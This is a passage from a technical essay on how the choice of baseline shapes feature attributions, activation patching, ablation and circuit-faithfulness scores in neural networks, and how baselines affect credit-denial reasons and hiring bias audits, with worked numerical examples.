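A remedy that takes less computation is to replace the random sample with 100 representative cases constructed from the data by k-means clustering. The attributions then barely change from run to run. But when Hwang and colleagues checked them against attributions that used the full training data, the top three features of a decision tree differed in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. The representative cases are a different reference distribution, so the attributions are stable but explain predictions relative to a different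 baseline.

### Comparing baselines on images and tables

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied integrated gradients with six kinds of baseline to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Baseline | Content | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero for every pixel | Gives no credit to black pixels |
| Maximum distance | For each pixel, the possible value farthest from the actual one | Contains a lot of information about the original image |
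| Blurred | A smoothed copy of the image | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbors |
| Uniform noise | A random value for every pixel | Gives no credit where a random value happens to match |
| Gaussian noise | The image plus random noise | Also produces chance matches |
| Training images | Many other photographs, with an average over the results | Needs more computation for a precise result |

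With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image receive no attribution because they match the baseline. White and green baselines have the same problem with white and green pixels. Averaging attributions over many baselines, either noise images or photographs, removes most chance matches, but the analyst then has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single image.

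To compare the baselines, the researchers took 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly and replaced the pixels with the highest attributions. If those pixels matter, the network's output for the correct class should fall quickly. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the researchers replaced pixels with blurred ones. In another test, they replaced a box around the center of the attributions. All baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

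They also warn against choosing a baseline because the pictures it produces look right. In one experiment, they altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner, which they confirmed by removing it. Integrated gradients with training images as the baseline highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, highlighted the outline of the digit and so looked more convincing.

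Uniform noise did much worse on tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared the same kinds of baseline using four attribution methods and five datasets, including data on card payments, spam emails and criminal defendants. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's classifications worsened. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often failed to beat a random control. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines generally did well, but none was best in every test.

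Haug and colleagues suspect that uniform draws produce cases unlike anything in the data, as happened with capital gains. Their results are weaker evidence for an all-zeros baseline than they may seem, because the researchers had rescaled the numerical features to have an average of zero, so zero stood for an average value. In the original units, zero could mean a defendant aged zero or a payment of zero.

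### Tests that need a baseline of their own

In these tests, researchers remove features and observe the output, but they must replace the removed features with something, such as an average value, a blur or random noise. The replacement is itself a baseline, and the choice of replacement can determine which attributions score best.

Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (2, 4), so the output is 14. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 6 and 8, so x₂ ranks first. With an average case of (0, 3) as the baseline, they are 6 and 2, so x₁ ranks first. A deletion test replaces the features in order of their attributions, and the order that lowers the output faster scores better.

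| Replacement values | Output if x₁ goes first | Output if x₂ goes first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 14, 8, 0 | 14, 6, 0 | x₂ first |
| (0, 3) | 14, 8, 6 | 14, 12, 6 | x₁ first |

In every linear model, each baseline scores best on the deletion test that replaces features with that baseline's values. If feature i has weight wᵢ, replacing its value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the feature's attribution against the baseline r. Grading baselines with a deletion test is therefore circular, because the researcher has to choose a baseline to run the test.

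Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence in image networks in *Back to the Baseline*. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that the best order for deleting a linear model's features depends on each feature's weight times its value if the replacement is zero, but only on the weight if the test adds random noise. Their proof favors methods that put the largest weights first. Because their noise only raises a feature's value, the output actually falls fastest if the smallest weights go first, though that order also ignores the feature's value.

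Unlike a deletion test, an insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings looked much more stable for one of the two networks that Picard and colleagues studied. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training images in the network's internal representation. A method may therefore score well because it quickly makes the input less strange, regardless of what the network does with ordinary inputs. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, did not make the ranking stable either.

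A better replacement might remove the information in a pixel without making the image strange. Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacements and found that the ones that removed more information also made the images stranger. With most of them, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of replacement values. Software that fills gaps realistically can instead leave the evidence in place. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the software will replace the snow with more snow.

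Picard and colleagues instead adjust a replacement image for each network until the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images. But the replacement image is another neutral baseline, and a deletion test that uses it will presumably favor attributions computed with similar images as baselines.

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the features from the training data as well and training a new model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual. This test can also mislead. Suppose two columns contain almost the same information and the original model uses only one of them, so a correct attribution gives that column all the credit. If the researcher removes it, the new model uses the other column and performs as well as before, which makes the attribution look wrong.

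Experiments that vary the baseline can measure how sensitive an explanation is to that choice and expose baselines with obvious defects. Researchers can use them to judge whether the remaining baselines are right or wrong only if they know the correct answer from another source.

### Checking against known physics

Physicists sometimes know which features should matter. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network on simulated particle collisions to pick out the rare ones that would produce a hypothetical heavy quark. They computed attributions for 5,000 of these signal events against three baselines. One was a vector of zeros. The other two used about 200 background events from ten known processes. Of these two, one weighted every process equally and the other weighted each by how often it occurs in the collider.

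The particles' combined sideways momentum ranked first with all three baselines. The physicists had expected this because heavier quarks release more energy. They also expected high ranks for missing energy and for the momentum of a particle called a lepton, but neither was among the top features with the zero baseline. The masses of the jets, which are sprays of particles, barely differ between signal and background events, yet they ranked in the top five with the zero and equally weighted baselines. They ranked much lower with the realistically weighted baseline.

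Bardhan and colleagues then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked features. With fewer than about 15 features, the networks were more accurate when the features were chosen with either background baseline than with zeros. Of the two background baselines, the one with realistic weights did slightly better.

This is good evidence against using the zero baseline to select useful features, but weaker evidence about what the original network computes. The network may use jet masses in combination with other features, or it may have learned to rely on them for no good reason. In either case, a correct attribution should credit them, even if a physicist would not.

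Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, ran a more complete check. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the physically correct explanation of each forecast without using the network. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, yet its attributions could differ most from these explanations where it forecast best. An attribution that conflicts with the physics may therefore accurately describe a network that has learned something else.

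Even though they knew the equations, Higgs and colleagues needed several reference explanations. They derived one for methods that measure how the forecast responds to small changes, one for attribution methods with a built-in baseline, and one for methods where the user chooses the baseline. They concluded that these families of methods measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation. A researcher who knows the physics can check each kind of explanation but still has to choose which kind to use.

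### What human reviewers make of the baselines

People also use attributions to make decisions, so another possible test of a baseline is whether it helps them decide. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in a setting modeled on fraud detection. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. They saw cases with the model's score and a bar chart of attributions, or with no explanation. They decided whether each case was risky, and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

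In the table, an odds ratio above 1 for clarity means that reviewers were more likely to call an explanation clear than they were on average. For confidence, the comparison is with cases without an explanation.

| How absent features get their values | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
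| Average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Real cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Real cases, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Real cases with a chosen model output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Altered copies of the case with a different output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

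The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst rating for clarity. Baselines made of real cases with a chosen output had the best insertion score, but reviewers found those explanations confusing too. Across individual reviews, none of the standard scores predicted higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume short explanations are easier to understand.

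Merrick and Taly recommended comparing the rejected borrower with real cases that have a chosen output, such as accepted applications. Reviewers rated this kind of comparison poorly for clarity, but that may not count against the recommendation, because the rating may be due more to a missing label than to the baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same display for all eight versions and didn't tell reviewers which one they were seeing. A reviewer who doesn't know that the comparison is with accepted applications doesn't know what question the attributions answer.

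None of the eight versions made the reviewers' decisions measurably more accurate, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest effects. Several still made reviewers more confident, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues think creates a serious risk of over-reliance on the model. Clarity and confidence are therefore poor reasons to choose a baseline.

Of the eight results, the one for the version that uses altered copies of the case needs particular caution, because its ratings may partly reflect errors in the attributions. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a network to predict the attributions. For this version, the network identified the correct top feature only 53% of the time, compared with 90% for the zero baseline.

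### Reporting the reference

If no experiment can show which baseline is right, readers at least need to know which one a study used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to state the assumptions behind the attributions they report. Their survey groups these assumptions into five choices, not all of which apply to every method. The choices are the reference an input is compared with, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the baseline to the input, the range of altered inputs a method tries, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network.

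Sarpong and Commey list the common options for the baseline: a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample of training cases, or a substitute that suits the type of data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

An entry such as "training data" would still omit many important details of these experiments. In the loan case, for example, readers need to know whether the population included rejected applicants. A study that reports a deletion or insertion score should also state the replacement values.

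When the reference set is sampled, the number of cases and the variation between draws matter too. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs together. For the German Credit applicant with the unstable explanation, the amount of credit had a median attribution of 0.042 over five runs, with a range from 0.018 to 0.088. It ranked from first to sixth and was among the top three features in three of the five runs.

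## Baselines for interventions inside a network

Attributions to a model's inputs show which words or pixels moved its output, but not which parts of the network were involved. To find those parts, researchers overwrite the output of one component while the model runs and see how the final output changes. They call this ablation. In a transformer, the component may be a neuron, a block of neurons or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to the current one. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components use, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word.

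Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves every component's output. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved one, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

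The same procedure finds different components if the second prompt is different. With an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, it finds the components that track the language. The activity saved from the second prompt is therefore a baseline, and a component's effect is the score with its actual output minus the score with the saved activity in its place.

This kind of intervention changes the network's computation while the prompt stays the same. If the score for "Rome" falls, the component's original output was affecting that score. An attribution to the words of the prompt cannot establish this. But the component still has to output something, so the researcher has to choose a replacement output as the baseline.

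### A constant and a signal

Suppose a component outputs 5 + s, where s is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, and the model's score is this output. For an input with s = +1, the score is 6. Replacing the output with zero lowers the score to 0, so the component's attribution is 6 under zero ablation. The component's average output is 5, so its attribution is 1 under mean ablation. If the replacement comes from another input chosen at random, the score stays at 6 half the time and falls to 4 half the time, so the attribution is either 0 or 2.

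Zero ablation counts the 5 that is the same for every input and so cannot explain why the score is 6 here and 4 elsewhere. The other methods count only what varies across the reference set. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

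A later layer could add the constant 5 instead, so that the component outputs only s. The model would give the same scores, but zero ablation would credit the component with 1 instead of 6. The results of mean ablation and of replacement from another input would not change.

The last two methods agree on average only because the score is a simple sum. Suppose instead that later layers turn the component's output a into a score of (a − 5)². Since a is always 4 or 6 for real inputs, the score is always 1. The table shows the credit for both versions when s = +1.

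| Replacement | Credit if the score is a | Credit if the score is (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | −24 |
| Average output (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a random other input (4 or 6) | 2 or 0 | 0 |
| Output for a paired input with s = −1 (4) | 2 | 0 |
| Constant that best preserves the model's scores | 1 | 0 |

In the second version, no real value of s changes the score, but mean ablation does. It sets the component's output to 5, which never occurs for a real input, and later layers respond differently to that value.

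### What each replacement asks

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test what would happen if the component contributed nothing. This is the right test for an engineer who wants to delete the component to save computation. The effect is misleading as a measure of what the component conveys about the input, and zero may also be far from any value that later layers received in training.

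*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation did not distinguish between two groups of heads. Mean-ablating either a set of heads linked to reasoning or a set from the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Zero ablation may be more sensitive, but the two groups may also matter equally for what varies between inputs, in which case mean ablation gave the correct result. The study interprets large effects of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

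Researchers can corrupt a prompt with noise instead of writing a second one. In 2022 Meng and colleagues added random numbers to the model's representation of a prompt, then restored components one at a time to see which could bring back the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore. A lot of noise may leave the model processing something unlike any real text.

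Mean ablation replaces a component's activity with its average. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), which uses it to find attention heads that matter for creativity, calls it more conservative than zero ablation because it keeps a component's typical activity. But what counts as typical depends on the text used to compute the average. If the component in the example averages 5 on the prompts for one task and 2 over all text, its credit for s = +1 is 1 with the first average and 4 with the second. Averaging over the task's prompts preserves the activity those prompts have in common.

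Replacing a component's value with its value on a random other input shows how the model would behave if the component conveyed information about that input instead. The replacement is a value that the component does produce, but it can push the model toward a wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a model that names which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the model's activity with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they took the replacements from prompts about athletes in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because it had information about the wrong athlete.

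### Paired prompts and what they share

A carefully chosen second prompt lets patching find the components that handle one particular difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". If Mary gives the milk in the second prompt, the answer becomes "John", the first person mentioned rather than the second, so patching finds components that track either the answer's name or its position. If the second prompt also begins with "Mary and John", the answer is still "John" but is now the second person mentioned, so patching finds only components that track the name. If Alice gives the milk instead, no name occurs twice, so patching finds components that respond to the repetition.

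Anything the two prompts share remains hidden, however important it is. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came across this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In one task, the model must predict whether a variable's name is followed by `.add` or `+=`, which depends on whether the program created the variable as a set or as a string.

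Gao and colleagues believe that the model solves this in two steps. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable. A later head uses the name to find that place and brings the variable's type to the end of the prompt. The two prompts in each pair differ in the type but use the same variable name, so patching the first head replaces the name with an identical one. The head then seems irrelevant even though the model depends on it. Early patching experiments gave good scores but unsatisfying explanations.

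They therefore used mean ablation, with averages over all of the training data. A stricter test would let any component outside the explanation take any value it had during training, and they found this test much harder to pass. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to flatter their results, because an unusual value should harm performance much more often than help it. This argument is less reassuring when a search selects the components to keep, as theirs does, because the search can select components that happen to work well with the averages. They also found that removing only the selected components severely damages performance. This shows that the model's performance depends on those components, but not that they could do the task if the other components weren't set to their averages.

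Paired prompts are also hard to write for broad behaviors. A prompt about Angela Merkel can be paired with one about Joe Biden by changing only the name, but an ordinary conversation has no obvious counterpart.

### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a replacement that needs no second prompt. To measure how well the model could do on a task without any information from the component, they replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

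They distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can cause damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, while what they call spoofing inserts misleading information, for instance by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. Replacing the output with a constant, or with a random value drawn independently of the input, deletes everything the component conveyed about the input. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. Random values cannot do less damage on average than the best constant, because their average damage is an average of the damage from individual constants.

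Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 33% as much as the average, and 18% as much as values from random other prompts. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. Rankings of the components from the best constant were also the closest to those from paired prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

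The best constant can make a component look less important than it is. If 90% of a task's prompts had the answer "Mary", a constant that always promoted "Mary" would preserve most of the predictions, even if the component normally had to find the name. The result also depends on what the constant is optimized for. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to minimize the model's prediction error on the task. A constant optimized this way could even correct some of the original model's mistakes.

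### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Patching can go in either direction. In noising, a researcher copies activity from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and sees what breaks the answer. In denoising, the researcher copies activity from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt and sees what restores the answer. Neither method has to involve random noise, despite the names.

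Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can give different results, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed into a third. Suppose the answer requires correct information from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other still has the wrong information. If correct information from one of them is enough, noising only one has no effect, and denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss both components in one of these two cases.

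Denoising measures what a component adds when it is the first to switch from its baseline value to its actual value, and noising measures what it adds when it is the last. With two components, the denoising and noising effects are 0 and 1 if the answer needs both components, and 1 and 0 if either is enough. The Shapley value averages the two effects, which gives 1/2 in both cases, so it would hide whether the model has a backup.

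Restoring a late component can also make earlier ones look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Noising identifies both components, since corrupting either one disrupts the completion.

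Real models have backup components. When researchers ablate a head in GPT-2 small that supplies the right name, other heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that adds 10 points to the answer's score would seem to add only 3.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablation can identify backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with values from other prompts, 0.70 with random values that matched the head's usual range, and 0.75 with averages. The study's own method, which ablates heads together, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements. In this case, whether other heads were also ablated mattered more than the replacement value.

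### Scores for circuits

A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that carries out a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually keep it intact, replace everything else and measure how much of the original performance remains. The result is a faithfulness score. For the task with John and Mary, the score is

(right name's score − wrong name's score, with only the circuit intact) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

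Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and reported a score of 87% when they replaced the other components' outputs with averages over prompts that mention three different names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. The score fell when they took the replacements from single prompts instead of averages, and when they replaced activity at every word position instead of only selected ones. It rose when they replaced connections between components instead of the components' whole outputs. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the model preferred the wrong name.

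The score also depends on whether the differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the difference between the two names is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and 3 and 2 with only the circuit intact. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a similar increase in the real data, where some individual prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

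They also studied tiny transformers whose weights come from a written program, so the correct circuit should be known. One model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, so under that baseline the circuit does not need the connection. The circuit does need it when the baseline is zero, because zeros delete the positions.

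Other researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and found that three automatic search methods missed it. But the searches used replacements from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the circuit counted as correct, adjusted two of the searches to work on connections and reran the test, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The connection is like the constant 5 in the earlier example, and whether it belongs in the circuit depends on the question. For GPT-2, Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and averages if it should only show how the model chooses between names.

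The choice of replacement can have little effect when researchers remove a circuit but a large effect when they keep only the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared three replacements in a language model the same size as GPT-2 small.

| Replacement | Predictions that change without the circuit | Predictions that survive with only the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
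| Average output | 74% | 5% |
| Output for another input | 75% | 3% |

According to Oskin, the survival rate with zeros is high because many components push against the model's prediction. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposition, so the predicted word can score higher than in the intact model. This also matters for Oskin's main result, that as few as eight components can produce a prediction when everything else at that position is zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 attempts, so the choice of components matters, but the test does not show that the eight would be enough if the other components kept their usual activity.

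Some findings hold when the baseline changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small recalls facts, and the same block of neurons ranked first whether the replacement was zeros, averages or activity from other prompts. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), by contrast, several gradient-based methods were good at finding important components when the test swapped activity between prompts, but much less so when it used zeros.

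### Damage from any change of the same size

Replacing a component's output also disturbs the running total that later layers use. Performance might fall either because the model lost information or because any disturbance of that size at that point would do harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tried to separate these explanations in MambaVision networks, which classify photographs and combine attention with another type of block called Mamba.

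Mean ablation of a block changes the running total by the block's average output minus its actual output. They calculated this change for each block, then made a second change by shuffling the order of its numbers. The second change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

On 50,000 photographs, mean ablation of a single block lowered the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision model by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points over the 12 blocks (90% interval: from 0.016 points more loss under real ablation to 0.044 points less). In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did, so the test can detect lost information.

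Ablating one of MambaVision's blocks does too little damage for a large difference to be possible, so the blocks may still convey information. Kousar and Zia found that the differences were about 20% as large as the damage in the smallest MambaVision model, 24% in Swin-T (another attention network) and 91% in DeiT-Small. The result was also clearer when they removed several blocks together. Ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned with one another. For the six Mamba blocks, the figures were 3.9 and 1.8.

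A shuffled change is another baseline, but it can do unusual harm because shuffling can put a large number where the network normally has a small one. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test, leaving the numbers in place but reversing some of their signs, and got similar results.

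They also replaced each block's output with its output for another photograph. In seven of the 12 blocks, this did significantly more damage than replacing it with the average output. Part of the reason is that the disturbance is larger. In the example with s, replacing s with its average always gives a squared change of 1, while using its value from a random other input gives 0 or 4, for an average of 2. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw's difference from the mean, so the typical disturbance is about √2 times as large.

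The choice of control can also decide whether a circuit seems specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit's heads and blocks hurt performance more than zeroing a random set with the same number of each. But zeroing another task's circuit hurt almost as much. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing the others did on average, and with a second method by 5.4 points more. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Comparison with a random set can show that a circuit matters, but comparison with other tasks' circuits is needed to test whether it matters for its own task in particular.

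*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a similar random control for interventions on smaller units called features, with the same number of features in each layer.

### The zeros in attribution graphs

Testing every component separately takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both text and speech, using pairs such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font". They adapted integrated gradients to estimate each component's effect, with the second version in each pair as an explicit baseline.

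They then kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score above 0.8. It contained 20% of the components in one model and 10% in another. They calculated the score by replacing the activity of every component outside the circuit with its activity on the second version, so a different replacement could have given a circuit of a different size.

Other methods have a baseline that does not appear in their formulas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs at Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, made of features that are usually inactive and often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each prompt, they draw a graph in which the connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

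A = a × w

In this product, a is the activity of s, and w is the effect of each unit of that activity on t. Since a × w equals (a − 0) × w, each connection in the graph measures a feature's effect relative to having that feature switched off. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so the attributions satisfy completeness with a baseline of zero. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for models that process images and text, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of how a model differs from the one it was trained from.

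Zero is a more sensible baseline for these features than for a whole attention head. Only about a hundred of the hundreds of thousands or millions of features are active at each word, so zero is the normal value for most of them. But a zero baseline can still give credit for something that many prompts share. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", includes features for the letters D, A and G, and others that respond to being inside an acronym. If the baseline were a prompt with a different acronym, the features that respond to being inside an acronym would probably get little credit, because they would be active on both prompts.

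A baseline of zero also hides the effects of a feature being inactive. Suppose a feature usually has an activity of 3 and lowers another feature's input by 2 for each unit of activity. If it is inactive on one prompt, its contribution relative to zero is 0, but relative to its usual activity, it raises the other feature's input by 6. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it cannot show that a model gave an answer because a feature that usually prevents that answer was inactive. The software package *circuit-tracer*, which produces such graphs, computes effects only for active features, but it lets users set a feature to any value, so they can test the effect of switching an inactive one on.

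The graphs also hold the model's attention fixed. They include the information that moves from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. In the acronym example's graph, "National" has hardly any effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its influence on attention, which the graph leaves out.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on integrated gradients, describes another difficulty with replacing the zeros with averages. The average activity of one layer does not generally produce the average activity of the next, just as a model's output for the average input can differ from its average output. Attributions that start from the first layer's average therefore do not add up to the second layer's difference from its own average. Zeros can have the same problem, since some layers output 0.5 when their input is zero.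 Apollo Research had not found a principled way to choose a baseline. Using a run on a second real prompt avoids the inconsistency, because each layer's activity on that prompt produces the next layer's, but the researcher must then choose the prompt.

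## Choosing a baseline when auditing for bias

American lenders already have to choose a baseline when they refuse someone credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two ways to select these reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either. The bureau amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but kept both methods.

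Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and accepts anyone with at least 100. An applicant has 85.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt | 20 | 31 | 11 | 26 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 17 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Savings | 20 | 19 | −1 | 22 | 2 |
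| Total | 85 | 101 | 16 | 113 | 28 |

The applicant's main problem is debt if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, and payment history if the lender compares her with everyone. Many of those who barely passed also have a weak payment history but make up for it with low debts. Because the score is a simple sum, each factor's Shapley value is her shortfall on that factor relative to the comparison group, with the sign reversed.

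A lender that gives two reasons would name both factors under either comparison, but if it gives only one, the factor it names depends on the comparison. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but lenders may choose the comparison that determines which factor is the principal one. The applicant does not learn which comparison the lender used. The notice also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that she has lived there too briefly.

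Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes these notices as a way to make lending more transparent and to protect applicants. But an auditor can't tell from the reasons for one refusal whether a lender treats groups differently, and needs a baseline chosen to test for that.

### Five baselines for one rejection

Suppose a hiring model gives applicants 5 points for each year of experience, deducts 20 for a career break and deducts 4 for being a woman. It rejects a woman with six years of experience and a career break. For each of five possible baselines, the table breaks down the gap between her score and the baseline's average score.

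| Baseline | Experience | Career break | Sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (average 8 years, 10% with a break) | −10 | −18 | −4 | −32 |
| Women (average 6 years, 50% with a break) | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| All applicants (half of them women) | −5 | −14 | −2 | −21 |
| Accepted applicants (average 9 years, no breaks, a quarter women) | −15 | −20 | −3 | −38 |
| The same woman recorded as a man | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

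If the baseline is men, the favored group, the attribution to sex shows the full deduction for being a woman. An auditor would count as bias whatever a woman loses relative to men for reasons unrelated to the job. This makes the treatment of men the standard, as economists do when they use men's coefficients as the reference. It could therefore excuse an employer who gives men points they don't deserve, because the audit would describe the problem only as a disadvantage for women.

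If the auditor compares her with other women, the deduction for sex disappears, because everyone in the comparison loses the same 4 points. Each feature's attribution averages zero across all the women, whatever the model does. Such an audit can find bias within the group, for instance against mothers or Black women, but it can't show that an employer treats all women equally badly.

Using the pooled population as the baseline gives a figure between these two that depends on the makeup of the pool, as it did for the moving company that hired only men. Here half the applicants are women, so the attribution to sex is −2. If 90% were women, it would be −0.4 for the same model. An auditor who treats a small attribution to sex as a sign of fairness could clear a company that attracts mostly women and marks every one of them down.

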